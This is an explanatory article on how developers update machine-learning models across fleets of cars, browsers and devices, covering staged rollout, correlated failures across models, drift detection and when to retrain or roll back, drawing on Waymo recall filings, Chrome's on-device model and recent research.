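# Updating AI models across large fleets of devices: data, testing, staged release and rollback

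## How one model reaches and changes many devices

Many cars, phones, computers and robots now run machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, or weights, learned from examples. A company usually trains the model in a data centre and sends a copy to each device. The devices that receive their model from the same developer make up a fleet. To change how the fleet behaves, the developer trains a new version and sends it through a network as an over-the-air update. The current model is the one running on the fleet, and the candidate is its proposed replacement.

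Carmakers once had to call vehicles in to a dealership to correct faulty software. An over-the-air update needs no visit and can reach thousands of vehicles within days. US regulators still call a safety fix delivered this way a "recall." Updates to phones and browsers may arrive without the owner noticing.

### One round of the loop

Updates come in rounds, and each round starts from what the devices recorded under the previous model. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes how it improves its driving software this way in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The cars record what their sensors pick up and how they respond, and they send some of this data back to Waymo. Data that devices send back to a developer is called telemetry. A separate model, called the Critic, searches the driving logs for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car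 did and uses them as training examples.

Waymo's "teacher" models are too big to run in a vehicle, so the company distils them by training a smaller "student" model to reproduce the teacher's outputs with a fraction of the computation. The student then goes into the car. Before that happens, the candidate drives in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked, and Waymo's safety process must find no unreasonable risk. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the company also gets cases from rider and local community feedback, and uses software to label recordings automatically. Both accounts are the company's own publicity, and neither gives the share of candidates that fail.

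Devices generally record far more than they can send, so something has to choose. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeSync*, built a research system for video cameras that makes the choice explicit. Small computers near the cameras run a lightweight model and give each video frame x a score,

Q(x) = αE(x) + βT(x),

where E is the entropy of the model's output (high when the model spreads its probability over several answers), T is a measure of how recent the frame is, and α and β set the balance between them. Only the top-scoring frames go to the cloud. There a much larger model labels them, its answers stand in for the truth, and the lightweight model trains on the result. The cloud then sends back only the parameters that changed. Accuracy came out about 3.4% higher than with comparable methods and about 10% higher than with traditional ones.

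This design has two weaknesses that also matter for larger fleets. When the small model is confident but wrong about a frame, its prediction has low entropy, so the frame may never leave the device. The small model also learns the large model's labeling mistakes. EdgeSync retrains a separate model for each location, unlike a developer who maintains one model for millions of devices.

Once devices install the update, their new behaviour shapes the next round of data. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but it reported that by 2025 it had far more driverless mileage than recorded human driving. Most of the road data available for the next model therefore shows how earlier models drove. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo withdrew freeway trips across its whole network in November 2026, after several of its cars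 had entered closed freeway lanes. Without those trips, passenger service provides no new examples of closed freeway lanes, so engineers must get them from older logs, test drives or simulation.

### What an update contains

The weights are usually the largest component. Google's Chrome browser can install Gemini Nano, a language model of about 4 GB that runs on the user's computer. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome downloads every new version in full, because the weights can differ so much between versions that computing and applying the differences would be slow.

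A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and send a small add-on, usually made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two smaller tables, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the device computes with W + BA. With d and k both 4,096 and r at 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Google's *Enhancing Gemini Nano* (2025) describes using such an add-on to improve summaries. Chrome checks for new add-ons daily and for new base models when the browser starts. An add-on works only with the base model it was made for, so each new base model needs a new set.

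Other parts of an update are easier to read:

- Thresholds turn a model's score into an action. A browser might warn the user when the model puts the chance of a scam above 80%, and a developer can change that figure without any training.
- Prompts are written instructions that the software places before the user's text when it calls a language model.
- Surrounding code loads the model, prepares its inputs and acts on its outputs. In a car it may also include rules about where the vehicle can drive.

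Changes of this last sort can be very quick. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives Waymo's account of one case. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. That same day, the company changed the maps and operating limits of all 3,791 affected robotaxis as an interim measure.

Code changes are hard to review, but a reviewer can read the old and new lines and trace which inputs reach them. Retraining a model may change billions of weights together. No single weight represents a rule such as "stop at cones", and subtracting the old weights from the new gives another unreadable list of numbers. The same weights also affect many behaviours, so training meant to correct one can disturb others. A LoRA add-on is smaller but has the same problems.

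Waymo concedes that it is hard to understand how models that turn raw camera images directly into steering commands reach a decision. It addresses this with a separate layer in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. That layer is itself partly AI, so some of the difficulty remains there. In practice, reviewers have to judge new weights mostly by running them and observing the results. They also have to run the whole package, since an unchanged threshold can become wrong when a new model scores the same cases higher or lower.

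### Robotaxis, browsers and security software

Robotaxi fleets are small and centrally controlled. Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 each appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The company owns the cars and has a record of the software on each one, so it can install an update without anyone's permission and tell when every car has it. Waymo reportedly plans to expand the fleet to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026).

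At any given moment, some personal computers running Chrome have the newest version of its built-in language model, some have an older one and some have none. Chrome first tests the computer's graphics processor and then downloads a larger version of Gemini Nano (for example, 4 billion parameters), a smaller one (2 billion), or none. Kerns (2026) explained in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that the download needs about 20 GB of free disk space and that users can switch the feature off. Chrome keeps the old model working while the new one downloads, then swaps them without a restart. It also deletes the model if the disk gets too full, even in the middle of a session, and doesn't download it again until a website or application requests it.

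The people affected by an update may not know which version of the model they are using. In a discussion on Chrome's developer forum, Steiner wrote that users won't know when an update has happened and that Chrome deliberately hides the model's version from web pages' scripts (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). A developer can look up the version by hand on an internal browser page, but a website that depends on the model can't check automatically whether the version has changed.

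Chrome's on-device model also powers scam detection, which Google presents as a way to protect users without sending their data to the cloud, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. Scammers can rewrite their pages as soon as a detector starts to catch them, which pushes the developer to update the model often and leaves less time to test each version. A model that is too lenient lets fraud through on every computer that runs it, and one that is too strict puts warnings on honest businesses.

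### Models on the device and models in the cloud

All three of these fleets run their models on the device. Many other AI products, including most large chatbots, are cloud-served, meaning the user's device sends requests to a model running on the developer's servers and receives the answers. The developer can update a cloud-served model for every user, or undo the update, by changing those servers. An on-device model has to be downloaded to each machine and fit in its memory. The developer also has to handle interrupted downloads and may have to wait for machines that are switched off.

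Running a model on the device still has advantages. A car can't wait for a distant server before it brakes. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also lists better privacy, less wireless traffic and no need for a constant connection, and it describes models that fit in a few hundred kilobytes for the simplest sensors. It treats the choice as weighing the energy, memory and processing power that local computation uses against the energy, bandwidth and delay of sending the data away. When inputs stay on the device, however, the developer loses much of the evidence about where the model fails.

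### Drift and corruption

Suppose a driving model receives an image x of a row of cones across a lane, and the right action is y. Four things can go wrong, and they are easy to confuse because each can leave the car in a lane it shouldn't be in.

- Concept drift is a change in the world that alters the right answer for a given input. Suppose a road authority decides that a pattern of cones which used to mean "slow down" now means "lane closed". The image is the same and the right action is different. In the notation of probability, P(y | x) has changed.
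- Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the right answer for each input stays the same. The repair season begins, or the service opens in a city where crews work at night in the rain. Cones appear more often and look different, but they still close the lane. P(x) has changed and P(y | x) has not.
- Data corruption means that the recordings or labels no longer match what happened. A clock fault pairs the image of the cones with the steering from ten seconds later, or a labelling error marks closed lanes as open. The road is as it was, and the next model trains on a false account of it.
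- Fleet-wide model drift is a change in the behaviour of the model on all devices, intended or not, brought about by one or more updates. After an update every car brakes earlier at cones, or every car drives between them. The change may come in one jump or build up over several updates, each too small to attract attention.

Papers use the terms for drift loosely. Dong and colleagues use "data drift" for changes in light and weather in front of a camera, which are closest to covariate shift. Raghuwanshi and colleagues give concept drift as the reason models on small devices need updating. Their remedy is federated learning, in which devices compute model changes locally and send those instead of raw data.

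A fixed model can go stale as the world diverges from its training data, and an update can make a model worse. Both raise the error rate, so the rate alone doesn't show the cause. Timing can help identify it, because damage from an update begins when devices install it and appears on those running the new version. Replaying stored recordings through both versions gives better evidence. If the new version fails on cases that the old one handled, the update made the model worse. If the old version does well on last year's recordings and badly on this month's, it has gone stale. The replay needs labels that were correct on the day of each recording, or concept drift will distort the comparison.

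Public records often don't show whether an update introduced a fault. On one day in May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covers systems produced from March 2022 to May 2026, and Waymo doesn't attribute the fault to any particular update, so it could have been there for years.

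### One fix for everyone, and one fault

The same filing shows how quickly a central update can reach a whole fleet. Waymo began installing corrected software on 16 June 2026, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it, three days before the company submitted the report. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and no owner had to do anything. In an earlier recall, Waymo cars had stopped for school buses but moved off again too early. All the affected vehicles had new software by the time of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

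Waymo estimated that all 3,871 vehicles had the defect. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, an example of correlated failure, in which many devices fail together because they share a cause. Developers limit this danger with a staged rollout, which sends an update to successively larger groups with a check before each step, and with rollback, a return to an earlier version.

A fix may not be sufficient even if it reaches every car. The June software was supposed to help the cars recognize freeway construction zones better. Between 1 October and 6 November Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes, and on 9 November three more, according to Rivers. None caused a collision or an injury. Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that California barred the company from the state's freeways and the new recalls followed. The autumn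 incidents may have had a different cause from those in May, but the cars were still entering closed lanes after an update meant to prevent it.

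## Choosing between one model for every device and several

Copies of the same model normally give the same output for the same input, so they all make the same mistakes. Whether the devices fail together depends on what they encounter. An odd arrangement of cones on one street affects only the few cars that pass it, but a scam page sent to millions of people in one evening gives much of the fleet the same difficult input at once.

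### How correlation changes the number of failures

Suppose a fleet has N devices, each of which fails on a given day with probability p. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two devices. It is 0 when one device's failure tells you nothing about another's, and 1 when the two always fail or work together. Each device adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number of failures, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds rp(1 − p). Together they give

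Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

With 10,000 devices and p = 0.001, the mean is 10 failures a day whatever the value of r. At r = 0, the standard deviation is about 3.2, and most days have between 4 and 16 failures. At r = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 32. A correlation this small would be unnoticeable between two devices, but it has a large effect here because the fleet has nearly 50 million pairs. At r = 1, all 10,000 devices fail together on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days.

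Knowing r still doesn't tell a developer how bad the worst day could be. Suppose that devices fail independently on 99% of days, and on the other 1% they either all fail or all work. Then r is 0.01, and the whole fleet fails about one day in 100,000. Now suppose instead that the failure rate varies smoothly from day to day with something like the weather. A beta distribution of daily rates can also give r = 0.01. With that distribution, about 63% of days have no failures and about 2% have more than 100, but the whole fleet practically never fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved more generally that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs can't determine how often all of them fail.

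So a developer also has to look for single events that could affect every device. One example is a bad update, such as the 2024 update to CrowdStrike's security software (not an AI model). Other events have little to do with the model. Over the Fourth of July, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Using a second driving model would not have kept them charged. Sometimes the common cause is unknown, as when over 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*).

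### Research on algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They compare it to a region planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Most of this research is about hiring and lending, and only some of it applies to fleets of devices.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's. Or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The theorem needs two conditions:

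- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list is still worth more on average than the second choice on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy, higher than the humans', at which each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both used humans.

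The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the humans. If both firms use it, the one that hires second gets the runner-up on a list its rival has already used, so it would prefer an independent human ranking. The proof then raises the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two methods. At that point, switching to a human leaves the firm no worse off, and if its rival switches too, the firm gains because it faces a weaker competitor. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, both firms will strictly prefer it, though they would still be better off if neither had it.

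The loss arises because the firms compete for the same people. Cars braking for a cone aren't competing for anything, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a shared driving model brakes worse on average. The theorem fits better where devices compete, for example for road space when one navigation model sends every car down the same side street. Even in hiring, the loss may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

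Work on repeated failures of the same person applies more directly to devices. If a speech model can't understand someone's accent, it will fail that person on their phone, their watch and their car. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (product of the k failure rates).

If three systems each fail 10% of people, by chance all three would fail the same 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail the same 1%, H is 10.

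Bommasani and colleagues trained small groups of models on census and credit records, with a different prediction task for each model. The models in a group either learned from the same records or each learned from separate records from the same source. Error rates were almost identical either way, but sharing records usually increased the number of people for whom every model was wrong. This effect was clear for individuals but mostly didn't appear in averages for racial groups, so a developer who compares only those averages could miss it.

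Bommasani and colleagues also built models for different tasks from one shared base model, much as a developer might build regional versions. On photographs of celebrities, these models had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch on the photographs alone. They suspect the from-scratch models had all learned the quirks of one narrow dataset. If so, training models separately on the same data adds little diversity.

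*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) also found that the deployed commercial systems it studied all failed some of the same people, and that improving the models mostly didn't reduce the problem.

### How far separately trained models differ

The best measurements of shared errors come from language models, because many developers' models have answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same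 developer chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

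The variance formula can turn a correlation into a number of independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence bears on another, and found a mean error correlation of 0.39. Nine models then carry the information of

k / [1 + (k − 1)r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

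Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and often outvoted the correct ones.

Chen found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation had predicted 2.3%. Because the result rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model.

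Researchers dispute how much of this overlap is a fault of the models. Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used and let difficulty vary by question. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated because any shared blind spot counted as a hard question. The correlation reappeared when they added other developers' models.

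Kohli could measure each question's difficulty separately because 100 people had labelled it. This difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real vote and a vote among independent models, or 13.5% with finer difficulty categories. This is decent evidence that the models share blind spots, though some questions may be easy for people and hard for every current model.

The distinction matters to a developer considering several models. Training them on different data might help if their failures in fog at night come from shared training data, but they will all fail if such fog is simply hard to see through. In learning theory, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) finds that running several models on hard inputs gives false security unless each has its own independent source of data. Developers who label data with the same large model, or buy it from the same supplier, don't meet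 that condition.

Partial independence still helps, as an experiment with ordinary programs written by AI, rather than models running on devices, shows. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people had separately written the same missile-defence program. AI agents wrote 48 acceptable versions, and each version ran on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent, and many versions had made the same geometry mistake. Majority votes among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst trios still failed on 419.

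*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all five, voting gave 24% of the expected improvement. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a program must handle. If device models behave the same way, using several different models will help least in rare conditions, which is when a fleet most needs that variety.

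### The case for a single model

A developer can do only a limited amount of testing, so having more models means less testing for each. If a model drives 1 million test miles without a particular failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 per million miles. If ten separate models each drive a tenth of those miles without the failure, the limit for each is about 30 per million. Closely related models can share some of the evidence, but the developer has to check that a result for one holds for the others.

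A single model also makes rare faults easier to find, since every device adds to the same record. When Waymo corrected its whole fleet within two weeks in June 2026, it had one driving system to repair. With several models, it would have had to identify which ones had the fault, then correct and test each one.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend the use of the same hiring algorithm across firms. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. This argument doesn't help a device developer, because the number of failures in a fleet isn't fixed. Their other main argument, that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm produces every outcome, does apply to fleets.

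They accept that a varied set of algorithms can pool more information than a single algorithm of the same quality. They propose combining the varied algorithms into one ensemble and giving it to everybody, though they aren't sure this is practical. Running an ensemble on a phone or in a car would multiply the memory and computation needed, and Kohli's results suggest the gain could be small.

Accuracy can matter more than variety. In hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms made the best hires when each used the latest model from one of five AI companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but also more accurate. A developer who gives half the fleet a weaker model for variety accepts more failures every day in return for some protection against a bad model.

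### Five ways to arrange a fleet

The options below can be combined, and most large fleets will probably use more than one.

| Arrangement | Protects against | Testing | Support | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global model | Rare faults that go unnoticed; unequal treatment of users | One model, in every setting where it will run | One version | One fix for everyone |
| Regional or device-specific models | Poor fit to local conditions or hardware; one bad model reaching everyone | Every variant | Several versions, and devices that change region | A common fault needs a fix in each variant |
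| Local personalisation | Poor fit to one user | The learning procedure and a sample of results, since nobody can test every device | Faults that staff can't reproduce | A new base model may wipe out what the device learned |
| Permanent holdback group | A bad update reaching everyone | Old and new models with every change to surrounding software | An old version indefinitely | Late or never for the devices held back |
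| Independent simple fallback | Failures of the main model that a check can catch | The fallback, the check and the handover | Two kinds of behaviour to explain | Two systems to keep compatible |

Splitting a fleet makes large failures smaller but more frequent. If the 10,000 devices at r = 1 are divided into ten groups of 1,000, each with its own model and failing independently of the others, the mean is still 10 failures a day, and the standard deviation falls from 316 to 100. But the chance that at least one whole group fails on a given day rises from 0.1% to about 1%. If the groups' failures were correlated at 0.39, like the errors of Kohli's nine models, the standard deviation would be about 210, and roughly half the reduction would be lost.

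Whether it is worth splitting a fleet between several models depends on how harm grows with the number of devices that fail together. A city can cope with 1,000 stalled robotaxis far more easily than with 10,000, so smaller failures are better even if they happen more often. A false scam warning does about the same damage to a business whether or not others receive one, and splitting the fleet doesn't reduce the average number of warnings. The stronger reason for regional models is that they can suit local conditions, such as road markings that differ between countries. Chrome similarly already sends different sizes of Gemini Nano to different computers.

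Personalisation gives little protection against devices failing together, because each device usually keeps most of the shared base model and its faults. However, the share of weights changed is a poor predictor of how often personalised models fail together. In language tests by Bommasani and colleagues, a method that left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged produced about as many joint failures as one that retrained them all. Developers therefore have to measure joint failures directly.

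A holdback group is a set of devices that the developer keeps on the old model, mainly to compare it with the new one. The group offers little protection against a disastrous update, since holding back 1% of 10,000 devices leaves only 100 working. The old model also becomes outdated, and when an update repairs a safety defect, people whose devices are held back remain exposed to a known danger.

A simple fallback is probably the most worthwhile option for a fleet that can hurt people. Nogueira and colleagues describe the recovery block, a design software engineers have long used, in which a test checks the main program's result and an alternative takes over if the result fails. In a car, the alternative might use distance sensors and a few fixed rules to bring the vehicle to a stop. It can drive poorly as long as it fails on different occasions from the main model.

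That independence is hard to achieve. A fallback that uses the same broken camera or flat battery as the main model will fail along with it. If the test checks only for collisions, it will pass a car that steers smoothly between cones into a closed lane. And if the test trips on every car at once, the fallback will stop the whole fleet in traffic.

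## Deciding whether to retrain, wait or go back

Someone has to decide when to replace each model in a fleet. Retraining uses staff and computing time, and the new model may be worse than the current one. Waiting lets the current model's errors continue. Going back to an earlier version is quick but brings back that version's faults.

### Putting a price on an update

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, measure these costs in a single unit, the cost of one wrong prediction. Their net utility is

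U = correct predictions − C_r N_r − C_a N_a − C_b N_b,

where N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retrains, alerts and rollbacks, and C_r, C_a and C_b are the costs of each. An alert asks a person to investigate while the current model keeps running.

Suppose a retrain costs as much as 500 errors, and drift has added 2 percentage points to the error rate. Over the next 10,000 decisions, drift causes 200 extra errors, so even a retrain that prevents them all has a net loss equal to the cost of 300 errors. Over 100,000 decisions, drift causes 2,000 extra errors, and preventing them all gives a net saving equal to the cost of 1,500. The break-even point is 25,000 decisions. These figures assume that the devices get the new model immediately. If they make 80,000 of the 100,000 decisions before they get it, the retrain prevents only 400 errors, fewer than the 500 needed to cover its cost.

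If 10,000 devices each make ten decisions a day, the fleet makes 100,000 decisions daily, so errors soon cost far more than training. But a candidate model with an error rate just one percentage point higher than the current model's would add 1,000 errors a day.

The price of a retrain also covers more than computing. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, include the experts who clean the data and deploy the model, and the risk of deploying something new. They proved an upper limit on how many retrains can be worthwhile. Let T be the number of periods ahead, α the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and L the most that moving the training data forward by one period can change the error rate. The best schedule then has at most

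T − √(α/L)

retrains. With T = 10, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, the limit is about 0.5, so the developer shouldn't retrain at all. The hard part is L, which developers usually have to estimate from past models.

### What sets off a drift detector

A drift detector compares recent numbers with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ too much.

**Error-rate monitoring.** The Drift Detection Method (DDM) takes a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one, so it needs labels. After n predictions it computes the error rate p and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n), and it stores p and s as p_min and s_min whenever p + s reaches a new low. With the usual settings, it warns when p + s passes p_min + 2s_min and declares drift when p + s passes p_min + 3s_min. If the low came at 10% errors over 1,000 predictions, DDM declares drift when p + s passes about 12.8%. A smeared camera lens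 or new road markings can both raise the error rate that far, so the alarm doesn't identify the cause.

**Adaptive windows.** ADWIN takes in any stream of numbers, usually the same 1s and 0s. It keeps a window of recent values and tries different ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. In its simplest form, it fires when the two averages differ by more than

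√[½(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)],

where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. It then drops the older part. With δ = 0.002 and 250 values on each side, the error rate has to jump by about 23 points. With 5,000 on each side, 6 points are enough. Small changes therefore take a lot of data to detect. A microphone that fails suddenly produces exactly the kind of sharp step that ADWIN detects best.

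The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** compares two samples of one input, such as image brightness last year and this week, and needs no labels. For every possible value, it calculates the share of readings in each sample that fall below that value. It signals a change when the largest gap between the two shares is bigger than chance would explain. The usual threshold is a gap of about 0.19 with 100 readings in each sample and about 0.002 with a million, so on a large fleet the test will flag differences that don't matter. A sensor stuck at one value produces a very large gap.

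**The population stability index.** Here the developer sorts the readings into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of older readings in bin i and aᵢ the share of recent ones. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 calls for action. If night images rise from 10% to 20% of a camera's input, the PSI is 0.08. If they rise to 30%, it is 0.27. A dead sensor that reports zeros fills one bin and gives a high PSI too.

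The two input tests can raise false alarms and miss real problems. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted, yet the model's accuracy didn't consistently fall. Under concept drift, the model can become less accurate even though the inputs may look the same as before, in which case neither test would detect a change.

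Some systems run several detectors together. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes software for small devices that applies PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to recent readings and ADWIN to the model's scores. An alarm can start retraining automatically, but the paper doesn't report how often the alarms are right.

### Telling a broken sensor from a changed world

None of these tests shows why the numbers changed. A developer who retrains a fleet's model on readings from faulty cameras also harms the devices whose cameras work.

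Sadeghian and colleagues added a separate check on inputs before they reach the detector. It flags an input when its average or variance moves more than three standard deviations from normal, when too many values are missing, or when one value repeats for too long. They had to adjust the repeated-value rule for each input because some healthy inputs stay at zero for long periods. A fault that replaces readings with random values from the same range can leave the average and variance almost unchanged, so the check also measures how much each reading differs from the one before.

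In one test, the check caught 99.9% of crude corruption, but only 0.5% when Sadeghian and colleagues changed the units on part of the data and removed a few values. They had designed that fault to get past the check, but a software bug that mixes up units would look much the same.

Comparing devices across the fleet can also help the developer find the cause of a problem. Winter affects every type of car in a region, while a faulty camera driver affects only one type, wherever it is driven. The comparison doesn't help if the fault is in the developer's own servers, because they process data from every car.

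### Waiting for labels

DDM, and ADWIN when it runs on errors, can only use predictions whose correct answers have arrived. If those answers take 30 days, these detectors can't respond to a change until at least 30 days after it began. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a browser developer may learn that a page was a scam only when a victim reports it. Input tests don't have this delay, which is the main reason to accept their false alarms.

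Retraining needs labels too, and they must come from after the change. A developer who retrains as soon as an alarm sounds may get a model trained on very little data from the new conditions. *When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) presents a test of whether enough new data has arrived. In experiments on four datasets with three kinds of model, the test did as well as or better than waiting for the best of three fixed numbers of examples (128, 512 or 2,048), without being tuned for each dataset.

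Faster labels don't always help. When Sadeghian and colleagues removed a label delay of 800 predictions, their method's utility rose by an average of 1,796 on one group of four data streams and fell by 21,179 on another group of two.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

A simple calendar can beat a drift detector. Dasari simulated streams of 10,000 predictions in which the right answers changed halfway through, and allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrains per stream. The model stayed frozen between retrains, as it does on most devices. Average accuracy after the change was:

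| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN fires | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often wasted its retraining budget on random fluctuations. When retraining was fast, it used an average of 11.7 retrains before the change and had none left afterwards. Slower retraining raised its accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7% after a sudden change, because no new retrain could start while another was under way. ADWIN triggered retraining too rarely during gradual change. The schedule's lead under sudden and gradual change was statistically solid, but its deficit under repeated switching was not. The setup also favoured the schedule somewhat, since a change at the midpoint always left it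 about half its retrains.

Scheduled retrains can be missed when the interval between them is shorter than the time needed to retrain and release a model. If retraining and release take 520 steps and the schedule calls for a new model every 500, every second retrain gets skipped.

Dasari also let the model learn a little from each labelled example as it arrived. With these small updates, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. The experiment used a simple linear model with immediate labels. A fleet developer would struggle to copy this approach, partly because a model that changes after every example leaves no fixed candidate to test.

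Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, reached a different result on schedules. Their method keeps a running debt,

Q(t + 1) = max{0, Q(t) + cost of any update − allowance per step},

and updates only when the expected gain outweighs a cost that grows with the debt. It estimates the gain from how far the model's loss (a measure of its error) is above its best past value and how fast it is rising. With updates allowed in 10% of steps, it averaged 73.0% accuracy on an image dataset with random bursts of change, compared with 55.3% for a fixed schedule. When change was slower the lead shrank, to 74.6% against 72.7% in one case, which is well within the variation between runs.

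The two studies probably disagree because their updates differ so much in size and frequency. Piaseczny and colleagues allowed about 25 small adjustments in 250 steps, so a mistimed one did little harm. Dasari allowed at most 20 full retrains in 10,000 steps. Releasing a new model to a fleet of cars is much closer to Dasari's case.

Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the accuracy of current and future models and retrains only if doing so lowers the forecast total cost, which includes the cost of retraining. On electricity-price data, it retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost of retraining was low and 0.1 times when it was high. ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases because it doesn't use that cost as an input. The forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets, and an earlier cost-based method did slightly better on the seventh.

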